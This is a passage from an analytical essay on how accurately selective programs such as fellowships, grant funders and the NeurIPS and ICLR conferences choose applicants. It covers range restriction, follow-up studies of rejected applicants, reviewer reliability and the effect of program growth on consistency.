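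Dong and colleagues proved that any program that fills a fixed number of places must have some instability. The usual machine learning model for predicting admissions therefore can't fully reproduce such a program's decisions, because it scores each applicant separately and predicts acceptance above a fixed threshold. A model that ranks the whole pool and takes the top of the list does better, but it can match the program exactly only if the program also uses a single ranking.

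The researchers tested how much this matters in practice with data on New York City high school applicants from 2021 and 2022. Most of the city's schools publish their admission rules, so the researchers could simulate the decisions of 199 school programs for any mix of applicants from the two years. They trained models on the 2021 results and tested them on pools with more and more applicants from 2022.

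The models became less accurate as the pool changed, and they lost more accuracy for rules with more instability or variability. Accuracy barely fell for rules with a single ranking. For rules that limit places, the models also got worse at predicting results for the 2021 applicants they had been trained on, because the correct results for some of those applicants had changed.

The experiment kept each school's acceptance rate the same, so it tested a change in who applies, not the effect of fewer places per applicant. It measured how well a model could predict decisions, not whether the rejected students would have done well. It is good evidence that a rejection depends partly on the rest of the pool, but it doesn't give a miss rate.

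A fellowship like MATS probably has high variability, because each stream ranks applicants for its own research. A strong new applicant interested in one topic may displace someone in that stream without affecting the others. A mentor who wants two fellows with complementary skills also makes the process less stable. Applicants therefore can't learn much about their chances by comparing themselves with last year's fellows, particularly if the pool has grown more in some topics than in others.

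The same problem affects programs that train a filter on their past decisions to save time. Dong and colleagues mention a highly selective American college that uses a predictive model to group and order applications before people read them. New York City avoids the problem when it tells students their chances, because it runs the schools' actual rules on an assumed pool of applicants. A fellowship can't do that if it relies on the judgment of a hundred mentors. A filter trained on its past decisions would reflect who got in when fewer people applied, and the fellowship would be most tempted to use it when applications had risen sharply.

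## Studies that followed rejected applicants

To calculate its miss rate, a program needs to know how the applicants it rejected would have performed, but it sees only how those it admitted perform. Kulatunga-Moruzi and Norman, in *Validity Of Admissions Measures in Predicting Performance Outcomes*, pointed out that research on admissions typically leaves this question open. Eva (2012), in a study of medical school interviews, called it impossible to answer. A few researchers have come close to answering it, either by tracing what rejected applicants went on to publish or by finding cases where rejected applicants were admitted anyway.

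### Why fellows' results are not enough

The Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, a German foundation, awards fellowships for basic biomedical research. *Selection of research fellowship recipients by committee peer review* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2005) found that papers by the foundation's fellows received considerably more citations than the average paper in their fields. It concluded that the selection procedure was "highly valid", but this comparison left out everyone the foundation had rejected.

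In *Selecting scientific excellence through committee peer review*, Bornmann and Daniel (2006) looked at papers that postdoctoral applicants had published before they applied. Even the rejected applicants' papers were cited more than the international average in seven out of eight comparisons, so the foundation could have had above-average fellows by choosing them at random. However, approved applicants' papers received 37% to 49% more citations than those of rejected applicants, which is much better evidence that the committee could tell applicants apart.

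Programs often test a selection score by checking whether the fellows with the highest scores did best. This can make a good score look weak, because correlations weaken among people a program has already selected, an effect called *range restriction*. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.50 with performance among all applicants, and the program admits the top 5% by score. The standard deviation of the fellows' scores is only 37% of that in the whole pool, while most of the other influences on performance vary as much as before. Among the fellows, the correlation drops to about 0.21. In a cohort of 100, chance could easily move it to anywhere between 0.01 and 0.39, so a program might see a correlation of 0.05 and drop a very useful test.

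Statisticians can correct for range restriction by comparing the spread of scores among fellows with the spread among all applicants. This works only if the program has kept the rejected applicants' scores.

Selecting on several traits at once can completely hide a score's usefulness. Suppose a program scores applicants from 1 to 5 on coding and from 1 to 5 on research taste, and has one applicant with each of the 25 possible combinations. Performance equals the coding score plus twice the taste score. In the whole pool, each extra point in coding raises average performance by one point, and the correlation between coding and performance is 0.45. The program doesn't know that taste matters more, so it adds the two scores and admits the six people with a total of at least 8.

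| Coding score | Taste scores of those admitted | Performance | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 12, 14 | 13 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 11, 13, 15 | 13 |

Among these six fellows, the correlation between coding and performance is exactly zero. The person with the lowest coding score needed perfect taste to get in, while strong coders could get in with less taste. But coding scores helped the program choose. If it had picked six people by taste alone, average performance would have fallen from 13 to about 12.7.

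*A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) calls this compensatory selection and illustrates it with professional basketball. Height helps in basketball, but among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, ranging from 5'9" to 7'3", taller players didn't score significantly more points or contribute more to wins. Short players reach the NBA only if they are exceptional in other ways.

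The effect can be strong even when the scores start out unrelated. In an example from *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, a school selects the 20% of applicants with the highest total of a science test score and a grade average. The two scores are unrelated among all applicants but have a correlation of −0.71 among those selected.

Huber and colleagues also simulated ten million applicants to a degree program. In one version, the admissions test was a valid predictor and overlapped with applicants' grades. Among the 10% with the highest total scores, the correlation between the test and finishing the degree was 0.003. Dropping the test from the total still reduced the completion rate from 62.8% to 60.8%.

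When the researchers replaced the test scores with random numbers, the correlation among admitted students became negative, even if the school rejected only 5% of applicants. The same thing happens in the small example. If coding had no effect on performance, the strongest coders would be the worst fellows on average, because they got in with less taste. Huber and colleagues therefore argue that a correlation of zero among admitted students is evidence in favor of a test. Their argument assumes that selectors let a high test score make up for weaknesses elsewhere, and that something else in the application predicts success.

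This changes how to interpret MATS's finding that coding scores predicted admission but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of fellows. That result could come from a moderately useful test, or from a useless one if mentors gave it little weight and chose fellows mostly for other strengths that good coders tend to have. The ratings of fellows can't show whether the test was useful.

### Rejected first, admitted later

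Late in the 1979 admissions round, a change in the law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to add 50 students to its new class. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews, in which each interviewer asked whatever they liked. They came from near the bottom of the school's ranking of about 800 interviewees, because those were the applicants still available. DeVaul and colleagues (1987) compared them with the students the school had originally accepted. According to Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, the two groups did not differ meaningfully in dropout rates, academic performance, clinical performance or honors by the end of medical school and one year of further training.

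If the originally accepted students met the school's standard, most of the 50 must have met it too, so rejecting them would have created dozens of false negatives. The comparison is unusually fair because both groups went to the same medical school.

With only 50 students in one group, a study could easily miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Medical school may also hide differences that would matter in research, because schools try to bring everyone up to a common standard.

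Dana and colleagues ran an experiment that may help explain why the Houston interviews were so uninformative. They had 76 Carnegie Mellon University students interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for one semester. Most also predicted the grades of someone they hadn't interviewed. They knew each person's previous grade average. The correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.61 without an interview and 0.31 with one. Previous grades alone had a correlation of 0.65 with actual grades.

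In one experiment, some interviewees secretly gave random answers in the second half of the interview, and their interviewers found the conversation just as useful as other interviewers did. The researchers knew everyone's grades, so no outcomes were missing, but the experiment covered only seven sets of semester grades from five interviewees. If interviews have the same effect on selectors, a program could spend more time on each applicant and still mistakenly reject more good ones.

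*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, by the economist Bo Cowgill, reports a field experiment that deliberately created a situation like Houston's in hiring for white-collar jobs. A machine learning model picked out promising résumés, and the company interviewed a random share of those candidates without asking its human screeners, including some whom the screeners would have passed over. The model's candidates were 14% more likely than the screeners' to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and those the company hired were also more productive. The gains came mostly from unconventional candidates, such as people without a referral or a degree from an elite college.

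Cowgill's result shows that the screeners had been rejecting people the company would have wanted after interviewing them. It doesn't give a miss rate, because candidates whom neither the model nor the screeners selected never got an interview.

### What rejected applicants went on to publish

A funder can look up the publications of applicants it rejected, even if it can't admit them. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008), in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, did this for two programs run by the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). Its Long-Term Fellowships pay for up to two years of postdoctoral research, and its Young Investigator program supports scientists who have recently started their own laboratories. In both programs, an expert interviews each applicant, committee members score the application from 1 to 10, and the committee ranks applicants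 by average score before debating whom to fund.

The researchers followed 668 people who applied for the fellowships in 1998 and 297 who applied to the Young Investigator program in 2001 or 2002. They counted papers up to early 2006 for the fellowship applicants and early 2007 for the others. On average, approved applicants in each program published 31% more papers than rejected ones. Their later papers also received more citations, 22% more in the fellowship program and 49% more in the Young Investigator program.

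Bornmann and colleagues counted individual errors using the *h index*. A scientist with an h index of 4 has published four papers with at least four citations each. The researchers called a rejection an error if the applicant's later h index was at least as high as the median for approved applicants. They called an approval an error if the applicant's h index was no higher than the median for rejected applicants.

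| | Long-Term Fellowships | Young Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 668 | 297 |
| Approved | 130 | 39 |
| Approvals counted as errors | 48 (37% of approvals) | 10 (26% of approvals) |
| Rejections counted as errors | 258 (48% of rejections) | 83 (32% of rejections) |
| All decisions counted as errors | 306 (46%) | 93 (31%) |

The paper's summary gives the share of wrong decisions as between 26% and 48%, but that range comes from separate error rates for approvals and rejections. None of the percentages is the miss rate, which has to be calculated from the number of applicants who met the standard.

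If the standard is the median h index of approved applicants, at least half of the 130 fellows met it. Adding the 258 rejected applicants who also met it gives a total of 323 to 388 qualified applicants, so the miss rate was between 66% and 80%. The same calculation gives 68% to 81% for the Young Investigator program. Most of these misses were due to the shortage of places, since even a perfect selector with 130 fellowships would have rejected at least 193 qualified applicants.

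Judged by h index, the EMBO fellowship committee was hardly better than a lottery at avoiding mistaken rejections. If it had chosen fellows at random, approved and rejected applicants would have had about the same range of h indexes, and about half the rejected applicants would have matched or beaten the median fellow. In fact, 48% did. The committee did better than a lottery at avoiding mistaken approvals. The Young Investigator committee did clearly better on both. Bornmann and colleagues think this is because more experienced scientists have longer publication records to judge.

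The results also depend on how many years of publications researchers count. In *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals*, Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar repeated the calculation using only papers from the first three years after each application. For the Long-Term Fellowships, the error rates rose to 56% of approvals and 52% of rejections, about what a lottery would produce. For the Young Investigators, mistaken approvals rose to 36%, but mistaken rejections fell to 26%. Three years may be too short to judge a biologist, and an alignment program that checked on its rejected applicants after one year would have even less evidence.

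The EMBO rates probably don't apply to a fellowship open to anyone. EMBO required applicants for its postdoctoral fellowships to have published at least one first-author paper in an international journal, which excluded most of the weakest candidates. An open program probably receives more applications that are easy to reject correctly. The share of rejected applicants who were qualified would then be lower than at EMBO, but the miss rate could still be higher if there were fewer places per qualified applicant.

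*Convergent validation of peer review decisions using the h index* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2007) studied 414 postdoctoral applicants to the Boehringer foundation, which approved 64 of them. Judged by the h index, about a third of the approvals and a third of the rejections were errors. The applicants had written the 1,586 papers in the study before they applied, so the result shows how often the trustees passed over someone with a strong record, not how often they misjudged someone's future. The trustees might have had good reason to pass over those applicants.

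The foundation's files are better evidence of capacity misses. Outside reviewers recommended a fellowship for 59% of the postdoctoral applications they assessed, while the trustees approved only about 20% of all applications. Across the doctoral and postdoctoral programs, about 65% of the applications that reviewers recommended didn't get an award. Reviewers who don't have to divide a budget may be generous, so some of those applicants might not have met the trustees' standard. But even if only two thirds of the recommendations were sound, there would have been about twice as many qualified applicants as fellowships.

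### The best of the rejected

A committee may be good at removing weak applicants but poor at choosing among strong ones. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* tested this with the EMBO data and 671 applications to the Dutch research council for the social sciences from 2003 to 2005. The council funded 119 of 370 applications in psychology and 46 of 301 in economics.

For each program, the researchers picked the rejected applicants whose earlier papers had the most citations on average, taking as many as there were awards. The table gives the average h index for work published in the three years after the application.

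| Program | Funded | All rejected | Best-cited rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch psychology | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Dutch economics | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| EMBO Long-Term Fellowships | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| EMBO Young Investigators | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

In all four programs, the funded applicants did better than the rejected group as a whole. In the Dutch programs, the best-cited rejected applicants did better than the funded applicants, although the differences after the decision were not statistically significant. At EMBO, the funded applicants still had the higher h index. In the fellowship program, the best-cited rejected applicants averaged slightly more total citations than the funded applicants (178.5 compared with 171.1).

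This comparison is hard on the committees because it compares the best 46 of 255 rejected economists with all 46 who received grants, including the weakest. Almost any imperfect selection method will leave some excellent people among a large number of rejected applicants. A fairer test would compare the best rejected applicants with the weakest funded ones, since a better committee would have swapped them.

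Bornmann and colleagues also point out that the committees weren't trying to maximize citations. The Dutch council funded research proposals, and a modestly cited economist can have an excellent idea. Committees may also care about a project's topic, its value to society, or bringing more women and minority researchers into a field. If they weigh several such criteria, the people they fund can be the best overall and still score lower than rejected applicants on any single measure.

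Other funders have had similar results. Melin and Danell (2006) studied the top 8% of applicants for a Swedish grant for future research leaders and found only slight differences in productivity between those who received it and those who didn't. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff looked at a larger set of Dutch applications and concluded that the council was good at discarding the weakest applicants, but that in the top half its decisions had no positive relationship with reviewers' scores or past performance. A program with many more good applicants than places makes most of its hard decisions in that top half.

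*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists whose applications for a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had scored just above or just below the funding line. The two groups were very similar when they applied. Narrowly losing raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH grant system by more than ten percentage points. But the narrow losers who stayed later outperformed the narrow winners, despite starting with less money.

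The difference may partly be because the weakest rejected applicants gave up, which would leave a stronger group to compare with all the winners. The researchers tested for this, and it didn't seem to account for the whole difference, so they suggested the setback itself had made some people better scientists. If they are right, a rejected applicant's later success can overstate how good that person was when they applied. The study also covered only people near the cutoff, so it can't show how many qualified applicants were far below it.

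### Effects of the award, and problems with citations

The main objection to these follow-up studies is that winning an award helps people produce more research, so fellows may publish more even if the committee chose badly. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledged in the 2008 EMBO study that their data can't separate this effect from good judgment by the committee.

If awards raise output, the EMBO study undercounts false negatives. Suppose a fellowship adds one point to a fellow's h index, so the median fellow reaches 4 instead of 3. A rejected applicant who reaches 3 is as able as that fellow, but the study counts the rejection as correct. The fellowship also raises the h index of weak fellows, so the study undercounts mistaken approvals too.

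The size of this bias depends on what happens to people after rejection. *Career Decisions of Unaccepted Applicants to Medical School* reports a 1973 survey of applicants rejected for the medical school class entering in 1971. Of the 1,933 respondents, most had applied again, and 27% had already got into a medical school in the United States or abroad. When rejected applicants quickly find something equivalent, the original award gives winners less of an advantage, and comparing the two groups is fairer.

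Studies that judge rejected applicants by their later papers also underestimate the share of rejections that were mistakes, because they treat everyone who left research after a rejection as correctly rejected. Studies that exclude everyone who left tend to overestimate that share, because the applicants who remain are likely to be more determined or more able than rejected applicants overall.

Citations are a noisy measure of merit, and the noise makes a committee look worse than it is. If a committee funded exactly the best 20% of applicants, and the correlation between true merit and later h index were 0.50, about 18% of rejected applicants would still match or beat the median fellow's h index by luck. About 17% of fellows would do no better than the median rejected applicant. The EMBO method would count all of these correct decisions as errors. Noise on that scale could account for a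 good part of the 32% of rejections counted as errors in the Young Investigator program, but it is less likely to explain most of the 48% in the fellowship program.

Citation counts can also make a committee's decisions look more accurate than they were. A young scientist from a famous laboratory may impress the selectors and also attract more citations than the same work would get elsewhere. Because prestige then raises both the chance of selection and the citation count, the study misses able people whom the committee rejected from less famous places. Citation rates also differ by field. At the Boehringer foundation, an applicant's field of study affected the risk that a decision would be classed as an error based on the h index, while personal ties to the foundation did not.

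The effect of the award, people leaving research and shared prestige all hide false negatives. Noisy citations and goals that citations don't measure make some correct rejections look like false negatives, and any improvement caused by the rejection itself would also inflate the count. The net effect of these biases is unpredictable, so the miss rates of 66% to 81% at EMBO are rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

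The Houston comparison avoids most of these problems because the extra students received the same training as their classmates and the school assessed everyone directly. A fellowship could learn more from a few dozen applicants it admitted despite low rankings than from the citations of several hundred it rejected. Most programs have never admitted anyone this way, though some MATS fellows got in by other routes, and Dutch medical schools have used lotteries to choose among qualified applicants.

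## How consistently reviewers decide, and whether growth has made it worse

It takes years to find out how rejected applicants turn out, but a program can learn much sooner whether a second group of reviewers would have made the same decisions. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, but disagreement limits how often they can be right. Two experiments seven years apart measured agreement at the same conference, before and after it grew more than fivefold.

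### Why disagreement limits accuracy

Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, in *Funding decision-making systems*, use a standard model from psychological testing:

score = true score + error

The true score is the average an application would get from a very large number of reviewers. The error depends on which reviewers it happened to get. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores, and the correlation between scores and true scores is the square root of the reliability. If the errors have nothing to do with how applicants later perform, scores can predict performance only through the true scores, so

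validity ≤ √reliability

If one reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.25, their validity (their correlation with performance) can't be higher than 0.50, even if reviewers as a group know exactly what makes a good researcher. If the true scores correlate at only 0.60 with performance, validity is 0.30.

Averaging several independent reviews helps because some of the errors cancel out. If R is the reliability of one review, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n reviews:

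nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

| Reviews per application | Reliability | Highest possible validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Growth can therefore do harm by reducing the number of readers per file. If applications double and a program assigns two readers to each file instead of four, validity falls by 16%, even if every reader is as careful as before. In the ranking model described earlier, lowering the acceptance rate from 10% to 5% makes up for a loss of about 15%, so the new cohort would be slightly worse than the old one despite coming from a pool twice as large.

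Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting their references. They also argue that if some mistakes are unavoidable, it may be better for reviewers to make them inconsistently, so that they don't always affect the same type of paper. The same argument applies to fellowships, because applicants can apply to more than one.

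### How far grant reviewers agree

In 1981, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published a test of how much luck affects grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They took 150 recent proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of them funded and half rejected, and sent them to new reviewers. A quarter of the proposals ranked in the top half of their field by one group of reviewers' ratings and in the bottom half by the other's. Unrelated ratings would have produced about 50%. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended roughly half on its merits and half on "the luck of the reviewer draw".

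Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this was too dramatic. The correlations between the old and new average ratings were 0.60 to 0.66, and the reversals were another way of describing those correlations. If two sets of scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.63, about 28% of proposals will fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. Harnad pointed out that NSF officials read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and that the economics program used a panel, which the study didn't repeat. Each proposal had only about four reviewers in each round, and more reviewers would have raised the correlation.

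According to *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond (2008) examined 10,023 Australian Research Council ratings, concluded that funding depended substantially on chance, and called the lack of agreement between reviewers the most "damning" criticism of grant review.

Pier and colleagues (2018) simulated a National Institutes of Health (NIH) review, using 25 proposals that the agency had funded, and collected 83 ratings from individual reviewers. They estimated the reliability of the ratings at zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.14. UW–Madison, where the lead researchers worked, announced that different reviewers of the same proposals had shown no agreement, and other academics have cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

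Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, replied that all 25 proposals were good. They analyzed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, along with 72 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) had reviewed. Reliability was 0.34 for one NIH reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they recalculated reliability using only the best-rated applications, the estimate dropped to zero in both datasets once they kept less than about 70% of the applications. This is range restriction again, because strong proposals differ less from one another while reviewers' errors stay just as large. Erosheva and colleagues also showed that when each proposal has only two or three ratings, the usual statistical method can estimate reliability as exactly zero even if the true value is higher.

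The table combines figures collected by Erosheva and colleagues with those from Hesselberg and colleagues, who studied four Norwegian funders.

| Funder | Proposals | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about 4 reviews) |
| Australian Research Council, top 78% | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 (about 4) |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 (about 3) |
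| AIBS | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 (3) |
| NIH, all applications | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 (about 3) |
| NIH, funded proposals only | 25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3 to 5) |

Range restriction may not fully explain Pier's result. If the NIH had funded the top 18% of applications by the average of three ratings, each with a reliability of 0.34, the funded proposals would still vary quite a lot in quality, because that average is noisy. A new reviewer's ratings of them would have a reliability of about 0.2, which is above the top of Pier's interval. However, the NIH had funded some of the 25 proposals only after the applicants revised them, which probably made the proposals more alike.

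Erosheva's own test may also understate how much reviewers agree about strong proposals, because it ranked proposals by the same ratings whose agreement it then measured. A proposal with one mediocre rating could reach the top group only if its other ratings were high, an effect called compensatory selection.

Reviewers' good agreement across the full range of applicants is of little help to a fellowship that admits one in 20, because most of that agreement is about applicants who have no chance of getting in, and the hard decisions are among the strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best. Part of that gap arises by chance, because when few applications score well, even two people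 who are guessing will agree more often about the rest.

Later results show a similar pattern. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* discusses a reanalysis of about 130,000 NIH grants, which found that review scores distinguished the top 2% from other funded work but had almost no predictive value from there to the top 20%. Among grants in the top 20%, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The NIH typically draws its funding line between the top 10% and the top 20%, within the range where scores had almost no predictive value.

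Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that adjusting for each reviewer's general leniency or strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from particular reviewers' reactions to particular applications. To reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers often treat as good, the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application.

### Two committees judge the same papers

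NeurIPS is one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, who ran its paper selection, picked about 10% of submissions at random and gave each one to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment in 2021. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other found a fatal flaw.

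The two experiments differed slightly. In 2014, the *area chairs*, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, knew which papers had gone to both committees, but the reviewers did not. In 2021, the organizers told neither group, but they did tell the authors, who had to answer two sets of reviews.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
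| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Papers with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Same figure if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

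The committees disagreed on only 23% of papers because most papers were easy to reject. Luck had a large effect on which papers were accepted, and about half of the program would have been different if NeurIPS had repeated the process with new reviewers. The estimate for 2014 is imprecise because each committee accepted only about 43 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 64% of that year's program would have stayed the same.

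The main risk for authors was the rejection of a paper that another committee would have accepted. Of the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted in 2021, either committee alone would have rejected about a third.

Those rejections weren't necessarily mistakes. The organizers asked area chairs about papers on which the committees had disagreed, and in 48% of the answers the chairs said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. If two papers are equally good and there is room for only one, the other becomes a capacity miss, and luck only decides which one it is. But some disagreements were about facts. One committee might have found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

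The disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16% when the organizers recounted, treating a disagreement as agreement if one committee had marked its decision as borderline. But people said in only 7% of their answers that the other committee had been right.

Cortes and Lawrence traced some of the inconsistency to individual taste. After they adjusted for how strict or lenient each reviewer was, about half the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that a paper's reviewers did not share. The scores of accepted papers had almost no correlation with their citations seven years later (0.05), compared with a correlation of 0.22 for the rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than at picking out the best, although the narrower range of scores among accepted papers may also have weakened the correlation for that group.

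### A fivefold increase in papers

In the experiments, NeurIPS committees were about as consistent in 2021 as in 2014, although submissions had risen more than fivefold. These results don't support many machine learning researchers' complaint that reviewing has become more random as the conference has grown.

The apparent drop in disagreement, from 25.9% in 2014 to 23.0% in 2021, is probably an artifact. Authors withdrew 118 papers from the 2021 experiment after seeing the first reviews, and these papers counted as agreement because neither committee accepted them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes them and reports a disagreement rate of 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014.

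The 2014 experiment was small, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. Based on Huang's figures, the disagreement rate could have risen by up to eight percentage points or fallen by up to seven.

Some authors in 2021 also replied in detail only to the committee that had given them better scores, which may have made the two committees disagree more.

The biggest problem with applying this result to fellowships is that the number of reviewers rose along with the number of papers. NeurIPS had 1,474 reviewers for 1,678 papers in 2014 and more than 8,000 for 9,122 papers in 2021, or about 1.1 papers per reviewer in both years. Each paper still got at least three reviews, and Huang estimates that four was usual by 2021. The experiments show that a selection process can grow fivefold without becoming less consistent if its reviewing staff grows as much, but they don't show what happens when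 the same hundred mentors have to review twice as many applications.

### Stricter cutoffs

Beygelzimer and colleagues also looked at what would have happened if NeurIPS had been more or less selective. Committees sorted accepted papers into posters, spotlights and a few full talks, and area chairs could mark decisions they would be happy to move up or down.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Improvement over random choice |
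|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All except posters marked as movable down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus rejections marked as movable up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

Under the strictest rule, one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that making the conference much more selective could make its results much more arbitrary, but that accepting more papers might not make them much less arbitrary.

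Talks and spotlights are an imperfect test of a strict cutoff, because committees also chose them for their interest to a broad audience, which may be more a matter of taste than overall quality is. But committees that rank papers only by score should also disagree more as the cutoff gets stricter. Suppose two committees' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.59, as in 2021. If each accepts the top 22.7%, about 49% of one committee's choices will be missing from the other's list, which is close to what happened at NeurIPS. That share rises to about 60% at an acceptance rate of 11.4%, and to about 69% at 5.7%, the rate at which MATS made offers in summer 2026.

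If MATS's selection were as consistent as NeurIPS's, only about 40 of the 126 people with offers would get one again in a complete rerun with different assessors. Most of the 2,203 applicants would still get the same decision, because the rerun would reject nearly all of them again. MATS may be more consistent than NeurIPS because it uses tests and interviews, or less consistent because each mentor is looking for something different.

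The calculation also suggests why selection might seem to be getting worse even when reviewers are as good as ever. When applications double and the acceptance rate falls from 11.4% to 5.7%, the share of places that depend on who does the judging rises from 60% to 69%. The people admitted are still better on average than before, as long as the new applicants are as good as the old ones. But a strong applicant who is rejected has more reason to think that different reviewers would have said yes, which is one argument for drawing lots near the cutoff.

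### Nine years of ICLR reviews

Two experiments are too few to show a trend, so Huang tried to cover the years between and after them using public data from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. ICLR publishes reviewers' scores and final decisions, but it normally gives each paper to only one committee, so Huang had to estimate what a second committee would have done.

The method has three steps:

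1. A statistical model uses 134,912 reviews of 35,617 papers to estimate, for each year, how much of the variation comes from differences between papers and how much from differences between reviewers of the same paper.
2. A second model learns how ICLR turned scores into decisions.
3. A simulation creates two sets of reviewers for each paper, passes their scores through the second model and counts how often the two decisions differ.

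The table gives the estimates for papers that received a decision, first with the number of reviews typical at the time, then with two reviewers in every year. The paper counts also include withdrawn papers.

| Year | Papers with reviews | Typical reviews per paper | Estimated disagreement | With two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 489 | 3 | 19.7% | 23.0% |
| 2018 | 969 | 3 | 25.1% | 29.3% |
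| 2019 | 1,555 | 3 | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| 2020 | 2,561 | 3 | 22.8% | 27.3% |
| 2021 | 2,974 | 4 | 21.6% | 28.1% |
| 2022 | 3,375 | 4 | 22.4% | 28.2% |
| 2023 | 4,919 | 4 | 23.3% | 29.2% |
| 2024 | 7,262 | 4 | 23.8% | 29.9% |
| 2025 | 11,513 | 4 | 24.2% | 30.3% |

While submissions to ICLR grew about 24-fold, estimated disagreement between reviewers rose by an average of 0.25 percentage points a year, well within what chance could produce. If the estimate assumes two reviewers per paper in every year, the increase is 0.62 points a year and statistically significant. ICLR seems to have offset some of this increase by adding a fourth reviewer in 2021.

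Even the steeper increase may have little to do with reviewers. The data include no withdrawn papers for 2017, but by 2025 authors were withdrawing 25% of papers, mostly weak ones, so close calls made up a larger share of the papers that received a decision. When Huang put the withdrawn papers back in, the increase fell from 0.62 to 0.21 points a year, and it disappeared without 2017. A more direct measure of reviewers' reliability, the share of score variation that came from the papers themselves, had no significant trend.

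Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that got a decision. The method therefore overstates reviewers' consistency, possibly because the public scores were recorded after reviewers had discussed each paper and their scores had moved closer together. With three reviewers, it predicted 24.0%, which is within the margin of error.

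The study also covers only nine years, so it could reliably detect a steady rise only if it was at least about 0.6 or 0.7 points a year. ICLR changed its rating scale in 2020 and again in 2022, which may have shifted the estimates. Huang wrote the analysis plan after starting to fit the models, and chose some of the comparisons after seeing results. The study is reasonable evidence against a dramatic decline, but it can't rule out a gradual one.

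By contrast, Hesselberg and colleagues found that disagreement among reviewers of Norwegian grant applications fell by about 12% over ten years, perhaps because the funders got better at matching applications to reviewers. The researchers had expected no change.

### Less time for each application

If the number of readers stays the same, more applications mean less time for each one. People who worry about growth often argue that this leads to more mistakes, which is plausible, but the studies of conferences and grants provide only indirect evidence for it.

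Some of that evidence comes from reviewers who missed their deadline. At NeurIPS in 2014, late reviews were about 4% shorter than on-time reviews, and late reviewers were slightly less confident and gave higher scores. Agreement between the two committees dipped while the late reviews were coming in, then recovered once reviewers began discussing the papers. Cortes and Lawrence thought late reviewers might have been more rushed, but there were too few papers to tell whether the late reviews had reduced agreement. People who miss deadlines may also differ from other reviewers in ways unrelated to time.

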